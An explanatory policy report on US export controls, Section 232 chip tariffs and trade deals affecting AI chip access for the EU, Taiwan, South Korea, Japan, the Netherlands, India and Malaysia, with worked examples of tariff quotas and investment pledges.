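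Trump told Axios that America's lead was the problem and that Europe was "losing their way entrepreneurially". Axios treats the restriction as part of a transactional approach to alliances but does not report that Europe conceded anything to have it lifted. The EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica only the week before, but nothing shows that one led to the other. The models' hacking ability is a simpler explanation for the restriction. The motive matters less to European governments than the fact that Washington cut off allies who had broken no agreement.

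### European sovereign compute

The EU is responding by building sovereign compute, which a foreign government cannot withdraw. It already helped pay for JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. European institutions decide who may use it and for what, but they could not have built it without an American supplier.

The largest plan is for "AI gigafactories", datacentres for training very large models. The Commission wants up to five, each with around 100,000 advanced AI chips, and hopes to use EU funds to attract €20 billion of private money. Several companies are interested, but obtaining the chips will be a key challenge, according to Brussels Report's *Securing AI Chips in the Global Race to Build AI Hubs* (2026).

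If the gigafactories used GB300s at $28,600 each, the chips for one would cost about $2.9 billion and need about 230 megawatts. Chips for all five would cost $14.3 billion, more than a third of the $40 billion that the EU told Washington it intends to spend. The gigafactories, which are the EU's main project for technological independence, would therefore also be one of its best ways to keep its promise to buy from the US.

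In April 2025 the European Commission announced a Cloud and AI Development Act, meant to at least triple the EU's datacentre capacity within five to seven years and to provide secure European cloud services for the most critical public uses. American companies dominate the European cloud market, so US authorities can use warrants to obtain data stored in Europe. A law can remove that risk for sensitive work by moving it to European operators, but those operators would still use Nvidia or AMD chips.

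These plans protect Europe against only some kinds of American pressure. A gigafactory running a European model, or a model whose weights anyone can download, would have worked normally throughout June 2026. It would also keep working if Washington stopped new chip sales, though it would fall further behind with each new generation of chips. American export law would still apply to the hardware. A European company that rents an American cloud or relies on Fable has none of this protection.

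### The arguments for integration and independence

Those who favour closer ties with the United States can point out that Europe has no AI chip that could replace Nvidia's at scale, and that a company that waited for one would lose several generations of progress. Buying now also gives European researchers and companies compute on which to build their own models. On this view the security requirements are a small burden, since Europe has its own reasons to keep advanced chips away from the Chinese armed forces. A record of careful handling would also help if Washington ever required licences again. Some governments are seeking closer ties on their own. Sweden signed a Technology Prosperity Deal in May 2026, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), although as an EU member it was already covered by the joint statement.

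Critics reply that Europe gets no security of supply in return. EUbusiness argues that the chip pledge runs against the EU's earlier measures for technological sovereignty. *We Must Prepare for the Post-Turnberry Era*, a commentary from Bocconi University's Institute for European Policymaking, argues that European concessions did not make relations more stable, because Trump then made new demands over digital taxes and AI rules. It also warns that Brussels regards the purchases and investments as statements of intent, while Washington will insist that they are binding. It recommends that the EU prepare its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that allows it to answer economic pressure by restricting trade, services and public contracts. Dutch chipmaking tools also give Europe some leverage over the chip supply chain.

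The critics are right that the written promises give Europe little. The joint statement did not stop the Commerce Department from drafting a worldwide licence requirement or spare Europeans in June. But retaliation would not produce a European alternative to Nvidia, and for several years Europe's choice will be how to use American chips. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments had decided to work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't". For Europe, that would mean buying the chips outright, running them in European-owned datacentres and keeping at least one capable model that does not depend on an American company's servers.

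This would cost more than renting, and the British projects suggest that access to electricity may delay it before US policy does. The tariff law expires at the end of 2029, in the first year of the next American presidency. European negotiators will be in a stronger position then if the gigafactories are connected to the grid and running, even on American chips.

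## Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands

Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands differ from most governments that Washington has pressed over AI chips because they are suppliers as well as customers. American companies could not make the chips without them. South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands are US treaty allies. Taiwan relies on American weapons but has no defence treaty or formal diplomatic relations with the United States. Buyers in all four places, like those in the EU and Britain, needed no licence for AI chips. Washington used tariffs to press for factories and investment in the United States, and export controls to press for matching restrictions on China.

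### What each of them supplies

Taiwan has the strongest position because TSMC fabricates the leading chips for Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Broadcom. The United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10 per cent of the chips it needs, according to the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). TSMC's first Arizona factory is in mass production, but the second will not reach that stage until the third quarter of 2027.

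South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most high-bandwidth memory. Their American rival, Micron, could not quickly replace both while memory is scarce. Japan dominates the supply of chipmaking chemicals, as CEPA points out, and its companies also make many of the machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the most advanced lithography machines.

None of the four seems to have threatened to cut off these supplies. A cutoff would hurt their own companies, which depend on American customers, and Taiwan and South Korea also depend on American military support. Their leverage is easier to see in the goods Washington has chosen not to tax.

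### The tariff on AI chips

On 14 January 2026 President Trump used Section 232, the national security tariff law, against imported semiconductors. The Commerce Department had recommended two phases. The United States would first tax a small group of AI chips while it negotiated with chipmaking countries. It would then impose a "significant" tariff on chips more broadly, with lower rates for companies that invest in American production.

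The first phase, a 25 per cent tariff, began the next day. It covers two narrow bands of chips, according to Mondaq's *Presidential Action On Semiconductors And Critical Minerals Under Section 232*, a lawyers' commentary. Chips in the first band have a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 and memory that delivers 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes a second. Those in the second have a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100 and memory that delivers 5,800 to 6,200 gigabytes a second. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act* names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X among the taxed chips. The tariff doesn't cover the H100, which has the same TPP as the H200, 15,832, but slower memory.

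President Trump's proclamation exempts an H200 from the 25% tariff if the importer will use it in an American datacentre with more than 100 megawatts of new power demand for AI. It also exempts chips for repairs, research, start-ups, public bodies, consumer products and civilian industry in the United States. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* therefore describes it as a tariff on chips not intended for use in the United States.

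The United States is probably taxing these imports, which Americans will not use, to collect a share of Nvidia's sales to China. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to China if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The government cannot tax the export itself, but it can tax Taiwanese-made chips when they enter the United States on their way to China. Importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export the goods, but the proclamation rules out such refunds for these chips.

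The tariff has cost the suppliers of American datacentres very little. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that about $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the United States in the first half of 2026 with almost no tariff paid. Hsiao credits the datacentre exemption, but this can only be part of the reason, because Nvidia's newest chips are too powerful for either band and would escape the tariff even without the exemption. Ending the exemption would matter much more if Trump also widened the bands or taxed whole servers.

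The Commerce Department had to report on the market for datacentre chips by 1 July, so that Trump could decide whether to change the tariff. The report had not appeared by late August, according to The Next Web's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026). On 2 September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said a broader tariff was coming, with an exemption for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. There was still no broad tariff on 26 November, according to Reuters' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US*.

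Washington made similar exceptions in the tariffs it proposed on 25 November under Section 301, the law on unfair trade practices. The tariffs would replace some of those the Supreme Court struck down in February and would apply to 14 economies, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the EU. For all of them except China, the proposal generally exempts chips, servers and most chipmaking machines, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't*. TSMC could still bring ASML machines to Arizona without paying the new duties. Tariffs on these goods would raise the cost of American datacentres and chip factories, which gives Washington a reason to exempt them even if the suppliers make no threats.

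### How an American factory would earn relief

Taiwan has the most detailed published terms for the second phase. Under its January 2026 agreement with Washington, a Taiwanese company building a chip factory in the United States may import up to 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties during an approved construction period. It pays a reduced rate on imports above that quota. Once the factory is finished, the quota falls to 1.5 times its capacity. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment* sets out these terms.

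Suppose a Taiwanese chipmaker sells a million wafers a year to American customers at $10,000 each. (A wafer is the silicon disc from which a factory cuts chips.) It decides to build an American factory that can make 300,000 wafers a year, all for American customers. There is no broad tariff yet, so the example assumes a full rate of 25 per cent and a reduced rate of 15 per cent.

| Stage | Made in the US | Imported | Duty-free quota | Taxed | Yearly tariff |
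|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No American factory | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion |
| Factory under construction | 0 | 1,000,000 | 750,000 | 250,000 | $375 million |
| Factory finished | 300,000 | 700,000 | 450,000 | 250,000 | $625 million |

The quota shrinks when the factory opens, but the factory's own output makes up the difference, so the number of taxed wafers stays the same. The yearly bill rises in the example only because the reduced rate appears in the published terms for the construction period but not for the period after it.

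The company could avoid the tariff entirely by building capacity for 400,000 wafers, or 40 per cent of its American sales. In 2025 Lutnick proposed that American factories make half of the chips the United States gets from Taiwan, and Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, refused. The quota encourages companies to move towards a similar split but does not require them to reach it.

The tariff relief in this example is worth about $2.1 billion a year during construction. TSMC is considering a factory in Texas that would cost $22.6 billion. If the factory in the example cost the same, about ten and a half years of relief at that rate would pay for it. Tariff relief could cover a large share of the cost, but the company would still need customers willing to pay for American-made chips.

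The relief also begins before the factory makes anything, which gives companies a reason to announce large projects and finish them slowly. Washington can limit this by setting the length of the approved construction period. The terms do not specify whether officials will count capacity in wafers, chips or dollars, and Cheng said in May that Taiwan's government would help companies negotiate their individual quotas, according to ANI's *Taiwan gets preferential treatment for chip exports to US under MOU*.

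A tariff on bare chips might affect Taiwan less than these numbers suggest. ANI's *Taiwan flags US semiconductor probe as bigger uncertainty* explains that Taiwan sends relatively few chips directly to the United States because manufacturers elsewhere first build many of them into other products. The larger risk is a tariff on finished products containing chips made outside the United States, which the January proclamation allows for.

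### Taiwan's agreements

Taiwan made two agreements with Washington in early 2026. In the January memorandum, it promised that its companies would invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and that its government would provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees to support further investment. In return, Washington limited its general tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15 per cent and promised the chip quotas.

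The February trade agreement added more conventional terms. Taiwan would remove or reduce 99 per cent of its tariff barriers and plans to buy $84.8 billion of American fuel, aircraft and industrial equipment by 2029. USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* says that Washington's preferential treatment for Taiwanese chips takes into account Taiwan's "economic and national security alignment". The American concession on chip tariffs therefore depends on Taiwan's policy towards China as well as on factories.

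TSMC accounts for most of the visible investment. It has pledged $265 billion in the United States, of which $165 billion was pledged by March 2025, ten months before the memorandum, and $100 billion was announced in July 2026. The memorandum calls for "new" investment, so if only the July pledge counts, Taiwanese companies still have to commit another $150 billion. *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that TSMC had also secured up to $6.6 billion in American grants and $5 billion in loans under President Biden. So tariffs alone do not explain why TSMC is in Arizona.

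On 4 December Trump attended the ground-breaking for the fifth phase of TSMC's Arizona site and repeatedly said that the company would spend $365 billion. AP's *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* reports that TSMC confirmed the figure was still $265 billion and said it had no timeline for reaching that amount. TSMC plans 12 fabrication and packaging plants and a research centre there. Trump has also accused Taiwan of "stealing" the American chip business, which its government denies.

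Taiwan's firmest concession may be on export controls. The government agreed to align its controls with the American foreign direct product rule for chips and chipmaking equipment, and to make no agreements with China on AI, biotechnology or quantum computing, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *What's in the New US-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026). In October the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said Taiwan would add AI servers and the most advanced chips to its list of controlled goods. Sending restricted AI hardware to China would then be a crime.

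When Kung announced the change, Taiwanese prosecutors could charge suspected AI chip smugglers only under other laws, such as those against false declarations. Kung linked the change to Taiwan's commitments in the trade agreement but gave no starting date, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*. Taiwan has its own reasons to keep such hardware from China, which claims the island, so American pressure may have brought forward a change its government already wanted.

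The Supreme Court's February ruling left the Section 232 preferences in place but struck down the general 15 per cent tariff, which Washington now proposes to restore under Section 301. The rate could rise to 25 per cent if Washington is dissatisfied with Taiwan's commitments, according to NOWnews' *美國產能過剩301調查出爐*. Taiwan's trade negotiators say they are confident that the lower rate will hold.

### South Korea's $350 billion

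South Korea signed a memorandum in November 2025 that promised $350 billion for the United States. Of this, $150 billion is for shipbuilding and $200 billion is for projects that an American committee recommends and the US president selects. Lutnick chairs the American committee, and a Korean committee can only comment before a decision.

South Korea may refuse to fund a project, but refusing could reduce its share of the profits and lead to higher tariffs. UPI's *South Korea faces limits on choosing $350B U.S. investments* points out that the two governments also judge projects by different tests. The memorandum requires the American committee to expect in good faith that a project will generate enough cash flow to repay the investment with interest. A Korean law passed in March 2026 requires South Korea's own share of the returns to be large enough. A project could pass the first test and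 fail the second if too much of the revenue went to the American side.

In June South Korea set up a state corporation to manage its $350 billion US investment pledge (CNA, *South Korea launches company to manage US$350 billion US investment pledge*, 2026). Disputes over costs and ownership then delayed the first project (Nam, *Korea's 1st US investment project stalled over unclear terms*, 2026). On 30 September the US and South Korean governments announced a $22.3 billion gas power plant in Encinal, Texas, a framework for eight nuclear reactors, and a joint review of a gas pipeline and export terminal in Alaska.

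The Texas plant is the project most closely connected to AI, though none of the three is a chip factory. *Korea, US unveil 3 investments in energy projects* (Lee, 2026) reports that the plant would have a capacity of 6,472 megawatts and supply electricity to datacentres, starting in 2029 and reaching full output in 2032. South Korea has paid $2.4 billion towards it, or 0.7 per cent of the total pledge.

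South Korea's investment in the US did not end the pressure. Trump threatened to double tariffs on South Korea if it did not join the $54 billion Alaska project, according to *Korea begins US investment but trade pressure persists* (Ko, 2026). Opposition lawmakers in Seoul accused their government of committing the investment money without enough protection against losses.

South Korea has neither refused the Alaska project nor committed money to it. Its trade minister, Kim Jung-kwan, said on 25 November that all three projects had made little progress. A $10 billion nuclear payment had no date because Washington had not said where the reactors would go. The Texas plant also had no contracted buyer for its electricity, according to *속도 못 내는 대미투자* (2026), a report in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. Kim partly blamed the American elections, so these delays do not show that Seoul is deliberately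 stalling.

South Korea has been less accommodating about its own industry. Samsung and SK Hynix have each pledged 400 trillion won (about $299 billion) for a chip complex in the country's south-west. Together, the two pledges far exceed the country's own pledge to the United States. In November, the US Trade Representative cited the complex as an example of state support that could create too many chips. It proposed a total tariff of 15 per cent on Korean goods and warned of 25 per cent if talks failed.

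President Lee Jae Myung defended the support four days later, saying governments now had a bigger role than individual companies. The Korea Times' *President defends state backing for chip industry against US tariff scheme* (2026) reports that his government also disputed the finding of overcapacity. The two companies still expected to sign non-binding agreements on land and infrastructure within weeks, according to The Korea Times' *Chipmakers set to sign agreements for Gwangju facilities amid US tariff pressure* (2026).

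The current memory shortage supports South Korea's position. But new factories take years to build, so Washington could still be right about a later surplus. The threatened penalty would mostly fall on other Korean exports, because the November proposal exempts chips.

South Korea obtained a weaker promise than Taiwan on a future Section 232 tariff. Washington had first said it would treat Korean chips no worse than any other country's, according to the Korea Economic Institute of America's *What the Updated U.S.-Korea Trade Terms Signal for Investors and Policymakers*. The White House's later *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump's Meeting* (2025) compares South Korea only with partners whose chip trade with the United States is at least as large as its own, "as determined by the United States". This seems to refer to Taiwan. South Korea can therefore ask for quotas like Taiwan's,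 but American officials will decide whether the comparison applies.

### Nvidia's sales to South Korea

On 31 October 2025, two days after Trump and Lee met in South Korea, Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 AI chips to the Korean government and to companies including Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. At the GB300 price used earlier, this many chips would cost about $7.4 billion.

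The sale needed no licence, so Washington gave up nothing for it. Nvidia also had commercial reasons to make it, since SK Hynix and Samsung supply its memory. But the announcement helped Lee show voters some benefit from the summit. The published terms of Taiwan's agreements promise no AI chips in return for its investment, though Taiwan had little need for such a promise because TSMC makes the chips.

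### Japan's $550 billion

In 2025, Japan promised $550 billion in return for lower American tariffs. Tokyo has less control over the money than Stan suggests. As in the Korean arrangement, the US president selects the projects, and Japan risks higher tariffs if it declines to pay.

The first two rounds, of $36 billion and $73 billion, went to energy and minerals and amount to about a fifth of the pledge. The largest project in the first round is a $33 billion gas power plant near Portsmouth, Ohio, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheets*. SB Energy, part of the Japanese SoftBank group, will operate it. The plant's planned capacity of 9.2 gigawatts is nearly twice that of the Abu Dhabi datacentre campus.

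Japan's trade minister, Ryosei Akazawa, said in September that AI and semiconductors would carry "very significant weight" in the third round. Until then, Japan had mainly promised the power that more datacentres would need, and there was no published share for AI or chips. The Netherlands has no separate pledge of this kind because the EU's agreement covers it.

| Partner | Pledge | Part for AI and chips | Progress by late 2026 |
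|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | $250 billion of company investment and $250 billion of credit guarantees | the company investment is for chips, AI and energy, with no published split | TSMC's first Arizona factory is in production; it pledged another $100 billion in July |
| South Korea | $350 billion | no chip projects; a $22.3 billion power plant for AI datacentres | $2.4 billion paid |
| Japan | $550 billion | no published figure; a larger share expected in the third round | $109 billion of projects announced |

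A Financial Times analysis in November found that the three partners had secured only $37.5 billion, or 2.7 per cent, of the $1.4 trillion they pledged in investment and financing. This figure cannot include all of TSMC's spending in Arizona, where construction began long before the agreement. The analysis attributed the shortfall partly to disagreements over the choice of projects and their commercial terms.

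### Controls on chipmaking machines

Washington's demand that allies copy its controls on China predates these investment deals. When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking tools to China in October 2022, American manufacturers lost sales that Japanese and Dutch competitors could still make. After negotiations with the Biden administration, Japan and the Netherlands agreed in principle in January 2023 to introduce their own controls.

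Since July 2023, Japan has required exporters to get licences for 23 types of chipmaking tool, whatever the destination. Japanese officials said this made the rules stricter than the American ones. But some officials complained that nobody could see how firmly Japan was applying them, according to a 2024 Financial Times report carried by the NZ Herald.

The Netherlands had already kept ASML from selling China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. From September 2023 it also required licences to export the better models of the previous generation, which use deep ultraviolet light. Both governments conceded much of what Washington wanted, but they kept control of licensing decisions and avoided naming China in the rules.

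By 2024 Washington also wanted Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands to stop their engineers from servicing chipmaking machines in advanced Chinese factories. These machines need regular maintenance and replacement parts, so a ban on servicing would weaken factories that had bought their equipment before the controls. The United States had imposed such a ban on its own citizens and companies in 2022. Kevin Wolf, an export control lawyer, argued that allies should do the same, to make the controls effective and to treat American companies fairly.

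The allies did not publicly agree to US requests. South Korea's industry ministry said it was "not aware" of any, while the Japanese and Dutch governments declined to comment. Valdis Dombrovskis, then the EU's trade commissioner, said the EU would be reluctant to restrict where Europeans could work because this was a question of personal freedom.

Some allied officials also thought that engineers inside Chinese companies helped them monitor what was happening there. Asian companies complained that Washington still let American companies such as Qualcomm sell chips to Huawei while asking allies to give up business. Ending those sales would have resolved that complaint, but the allies would still have wanted to know what Chinese factories could do.

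The December 2024 rule on foreign-made tools gave allies a stronger reason to cooperate. BIS exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls, but not South Korea or Taiwan. A government that copied the American rules could therefore spare its companies from needing BIS licences for exports covered by the rule.

The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2026, would make this threat more explicit. It would press allied governments to match American restrictions on chipmaking machines and servicing, and would extend US controls to companies from countries that did not. ASML would have the most to lose because it still sells older deep ultraviolet machines to China and services those already there.

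Such a law could close gaps faster than negotiation, but it would weaken the allies' reason for keeping separate controls. Dutch officials can watch ASML's exports more closely than BIS can from Washington. If they stopped cooperating, BIS would have to enforce its rules on ASML largely by threatening to cut off its American parts and technology. ASML needs those parts and American chipmakers need its machines, so carrying out the threat would harm both sides.

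### Korean factories in China

South Korea is more exposed than Japan or the Netherlands because its chipmakers own large factories in China. Samsung makes memory chips in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes them in Wuxi and Dalian. These factories use American tools, so the October 2022 controls could have stopped them from replacing or upgrading equipment.

BIS first gave the companies one-year permissions. In October 2023 it gave their factories "validated end user" status, which covered most American tools and had no expiry date. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw this status on 31 December. It said it intended to license what the factories needed to keep operating, but not what they needed to expand or upgrade.

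At the end of 2025 the US government gave Samsung and SK Hynix annual approvals to bring chipmaking tools into their factories in China during 2026. The companies avoided an interruption, but they lost the open-ended permission that had allowed them to plan several years ahead. A memory factory that cannot upgrade its machines will gradually become less competitive, even if it never stops production.

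The security argument for the limits is that a more advanced factory in China could train Chinese engineers and strengthen local suppliers. Whatever its original purpose, annual approval also gives Washington a chance to bargain with Seoul each year. The companies have approval for 2026 but need it again for 2027, while South Korea is trying to keep its general tariff at 15 per cent. Hearings on that tariff are due to begin on 25 January.

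## Trade agreements with India and Malaysia

India and Malaysia have no defence treaty with the United States, and both negotiated under the threat of high tariffs. Each reached a trade deal that mentions chips and datacentre equipment. In exchange, India made it easier for American companies to sell hardware and use datacentres there, while Malaysia agreed to follow American restrictions on trade with other countries, which in practice would mostly mean China. Neither deal had taken effect by late November 2026.

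### India's framework of February 2026

By August 2025 Trump had raised tariffs on Indian goods to 50 per cent. Mattoo reports in *US proposes up to 25% ‘excess capacity’ tariff on India* that half of this was a "reciprocal" tariff and half a penalty for buying Russian oil. On 7 February 2026 the two governments announced a framework for an interim trade agreement. Washington would drop the penalty and lower the remaining tariff to 18 per cent. India would cut or remove its tariffs on all American industrial goods and many farm products. It also "intends" to buy $500 billion of American energy, aircraft, technology and other goods over five years.

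The White House's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026) covers AI chips in one sentence, which says the two countries "will significantly increase trade in technology products", including graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) and other datacentre goods. This is an aim with no quantity or deadline, and the statement does not commit BIS to approving export licences.

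India escaped the limits that President Biden had planned because BIS decided in May 2025, nine months before the framework, not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. The Indian Express nevertheless saw the escape as a sign that India had won favourable terms. Indian buyers, like European ones, did not need licences in February 2026, so the promise of more trade gave them nothing new. It also would not have exempted them from the worldwide licence requirement that the Commerce Department drafted early that year.

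India made the firmest commitment on hardware, agreeing to eliminate import licensing procedures that delay or limit sales of American information technology, as Aryan (2026) also reports. The framework therefore removes an Indian obstacle to the trade in datacentre equipment but does not prevent the United States from restricting it.

The Indian government cannot buy many chips itself. Its IndiaAI Mission, which subsidises computing power for start-ups and researchers, has installed about 40,000 GPUs. The mission's budget for 2026–27 is 10 billion rupees (about $115 million), half the previous year's. That would buy roughly 4,000 GB300s at the price used earlier for G42's chips. Any large increase in trade would therefore have to come from private companies, and American cloud companies have the biggest plans.

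### The tax holiday to 2047

During the trade talks, American officials had asked for tax breaks, affordable land, energy and water, and duty exemptions on some imports for those companies, the Indian Express reports. The two governments already shared the goal of speeding up the building of American-origin AI infrastructure in India. It was part of TRUST, a technology initiative that Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi launched in February 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

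On 1 February 2026, six days before the framework, Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman announced a tax holiday until 2047 for "any foreign company that provides cloud services to customers globally" from Indian datacentres, as quoted in Outlook Business' *AI Booster*. The company must use a datacentre operator approved by the Indian government. India will then not tax its earnings from customers abroad, but sales to Indian customers must go through an Indian reseller and remain taxable, according to Bloomberg Government's *India Budget Paved Way for Tech Investment with Tax Certainty*.

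Suppose an American cloud company's Indian subsidiary spends $100 million a year running a datacentre for its parent. The budget proposes a "safe harbour" margin of 15 per cent, a profit rate that tax officials accept without dispute. The subsidiary could charge its parent $115 million and pay Indian tax on a profit of $15 million. If the parent sold the computing power to customers in Germany and Japan for $200 million, India would exempt that income from tax. Without the exemption, tax officials could claim that the parent's Indian servers gave it a taxable presence there.

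The tax holiday met one of Washington's main requests, but India had its own reasons for it. The Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's press office, presents it as part of a plan to make India a global hub for cloud computing and AI. The tax holiday is also open to companies from other countries. Some of the largest American projects were announced before it. Google announced a $15 billion investment in October 2025, including a one-gigawatt datacentre with about as much capacity as all of India's existing datacentres combined. Microsoft followed in December with $17.5 billion, mainly for AI datacentres. Both companies may have expected a tax break, but India had not yet publicly promised one.

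The exemption does little for Indian companies that are short of computing power. It rewards foreign companies for serving customers abroad, so India could host far more chips without its start-ups being able to use many of them.

### India's negotiations since February

The Supreme Court struck down the "reciprocal" tariffs 13 days after the announcement. India's rate fell to 10 per cent and has stayed there under two other tariff laws. The framework lets either country modify its commitments if the other changes its tariffs, so India had good grounds to reopen the terms, but it has kept negotiating instead. In August the two sides were discussing India's data rules and access to its digital market, according to Outlook Business' *India may open up digital rules for US trade deal*. India also joined Pax Silica in February, the Asia Society notes.

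On 25 November the US Trade Representative proposed replacing the current 10 per cent tariff on Indian goods with one of 25 per cent, or 17 per cent if India signs a trade deal. In February a deal would have cut India's tariff by 32 percentage points. Now the tariff would rise by seven points with a deal and by 15 without one.

The Global Trade Research Initiative, a think tank in Delhi, called the two rates a deliberate attempt to extract one-sided concessions and urged India to reject the deal, according to Business Standard's *US proposes up to 25% tariff on India*. The Indian government still wants an agreement, and Mattoo expects Modi to discuss it with Trump at the G20 summit in Florida in December. Until the two countries sign, the sentence on GPUs remains a stated aim. American cloud companies do not need a deal to get the tax holiday, which is a separate Indian measure.

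### What Malaysia received

Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. The United States had threatened Malaysia with a 25 per cent tariff in July and lowered it to 19 per cent in August. The agreement kept that rate and exempted 1,711 types of product. These made up about 12 per cent of Malaysia's exports to the United States in 2024, according to The Nation Thailand's *Malaysia says US trade pact no longer applies after tariff ruling* (2026).

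The United States did not promise Malaysia AI chips, saying only that it "may" take Malaysia's cooperation on security into account when applying its export controls. It made a similarly weak offer on Section 232 tariffs, although chips made up more than a quarter of Malaysia's exports to the United States in 2024.

In return, Malaysia agreed to open its market to many American goods and to facilitate about $70 billion of investment in the United States over ten years. It also agreed not to make American cloud companies pay into a domestic fund. The White House's *Joint Statement on United States-Malaysia Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) lists purchases of chips, aerospace parts and datacentre equipment worth $150 billion, but does not give a figure for each.

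Malaysia's trade minister had put these purchases at "up to" $150 billion over five years in August, according to The Star's *Malaysia agrees to boost tech, LNG purchases from U.S* (2025). That is up to $30 billion a year, about the same as Malaysia's total imports from the United States in 2024, so those imports would roughly double if the purchases were all new. The figure probably includes a good deal of existing business. The trade ministry has said the larger total the minister gave for the deal includes purchases that companies make for their own operations.

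### The alignment clauses

The full text of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (American Presidency Project, 2025) has four provisions on Malaysia's dealings with other countries.

Under Article 5.1, if the United States restricts imports of goods or services from another country on economic or national security grounds, it may notify Malaysia. Malaysia "shall" then adopt a measure with "equivalent restrictive effect" or agree on a timetable with the United States. For example, if Washington banned Chinese-made servers, it could ask Malaysia to keep them out too.

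Article 5.2, on exports and sanctions, requires Malaysia to bring its rules into line with "all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". Malaysian companies may not "backfill", which means supplying what American companies are no longer allowed to supply. The government must also cooperate "with a view to restricting" business with companies on American blacklists. These include the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that exporters generally need a licence to supply. Huawei has been on it since 2019.

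Article 3.3 requires Malaysia to consult Washington before it makes a new digital trade agreement that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". Under Article 5.3, if Malaysia signs a new, wider trade agreement that jeopardizes those interests and talks fail, the United States may end its own agreement with Malaysia and restore the higher tariff.

| Subject | India's framework | Malaysia's agreement |
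|---|---|---|
| Status in late November 2026 | final agreement not signed | signed but not ratified |
| American tariff in the deal | 18 per cent, down from 50 | 19 per cent, down from a threatened 25 |
| American export controls | "cooperation" | align with all that are in force |
| American import restrictions on other countries | "complementary actions" against their "non-market policies" | match them where there is a shared concern |
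| New agreements with other countries | no clause | consult Washington first, or risk losing the deal |
| American cloud companies | tax holiday to 2047, outside the framework | no payments into a domestic fund |

India's concessions reduce its tax revenue and the protection of some of its producers, but it can foresee most of these losses. Malaysia's losses depend on future US policy. If "in force" includes controls that BIS adopts later, a new US rule on China could oblige Malaysia to change its own rules. Malaysia trades heavily with both countries, so it could lose more from this obligation than from a tax exemption.

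Washington also pressed India over a third country, taxing Indian exports because India bought Russian oil. But Washington could lift that tariff, and the framework does not require India to copy American sanctions. India's larger market probably helped it resist such a clause. Washington also had a more specific worry about Malaysia, that smugglers were sending American chips through the country to China.

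Cambodia signed an agreement on the same day as Malaysia, with very similar clauses on import restrictions and export controls. Thailand and Vietnam had no final agreements to compare by late November 2026, according to *Status of Asian nations' trade talks with Trump* (2026).

### The argument over sovereignty

Critics in Malaysia called the agreement an "act of surrender". Zafrul Aziz, then trade minister, told parliament that the agreement reflected "geopolitical reality" for a trading nation that deals with the world's largest economy. He said that Article 5.1 had "guardrails" and that Malaysia would act only if necessary, according to The Nation Thailand's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed ‘act of surrender’ amid sovereignty concerns*.

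His ministry, MITI, set out a longer defence in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025). It argued that Article 5.1 applies only when the two countries share a concern, that they would hold discussions first, and that Malaysia would act under its own laws. The article does refer to a "shared economic or national security concern", but it does not specify who decides whether a concern is shared, and the duty begins when Washington sends a notification, not when the two sides agree. Malaysia could refuse to act by denying that it shared the concern, but Washington would still be free to raise its tariffs.

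The ministry is less convincing on Article 5.2. It describes the article as "merely" providing for cooperation on sensitive goods, subject to Malaysian law, but leaves out the requirement to align with all American export controls. Malaysia would implement that requirement through its own regulatory process, which gives it some control over how and when it aligns, but the agreement doesn't make alignment optional.

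The ministry has a better case on new trade agreements. Washington could not veto them, and the clause would not affect existing agreements, such as those of the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN. Either country can leave the deal for any reason with 180 days' notice, so the clause mainly serves as a warning to Malaysia about which kind of new agreement might make the United States leave.

Five opposition members of parliament sued Anwar and the government over the agreement. In June 2026 the government applied to have the case struck out, according to The Star's *Anwar, govt apply to strike out MPs' suit over US tariff deal* (2026).

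### Malaysia's permit rule for AI chips

Malaysia began controlling AI chip exports three months before it signed the agreement. On 14 July 2025 the trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips, or moving them through Malaysia to another country, would need a permit. Chee (2025) notes in *Malaysia Puts US AI Chips On Tighter Export Control* that the announcement came a week after reports that Washington might restrict chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. The timing suggests that the threat at least hurried the decision.

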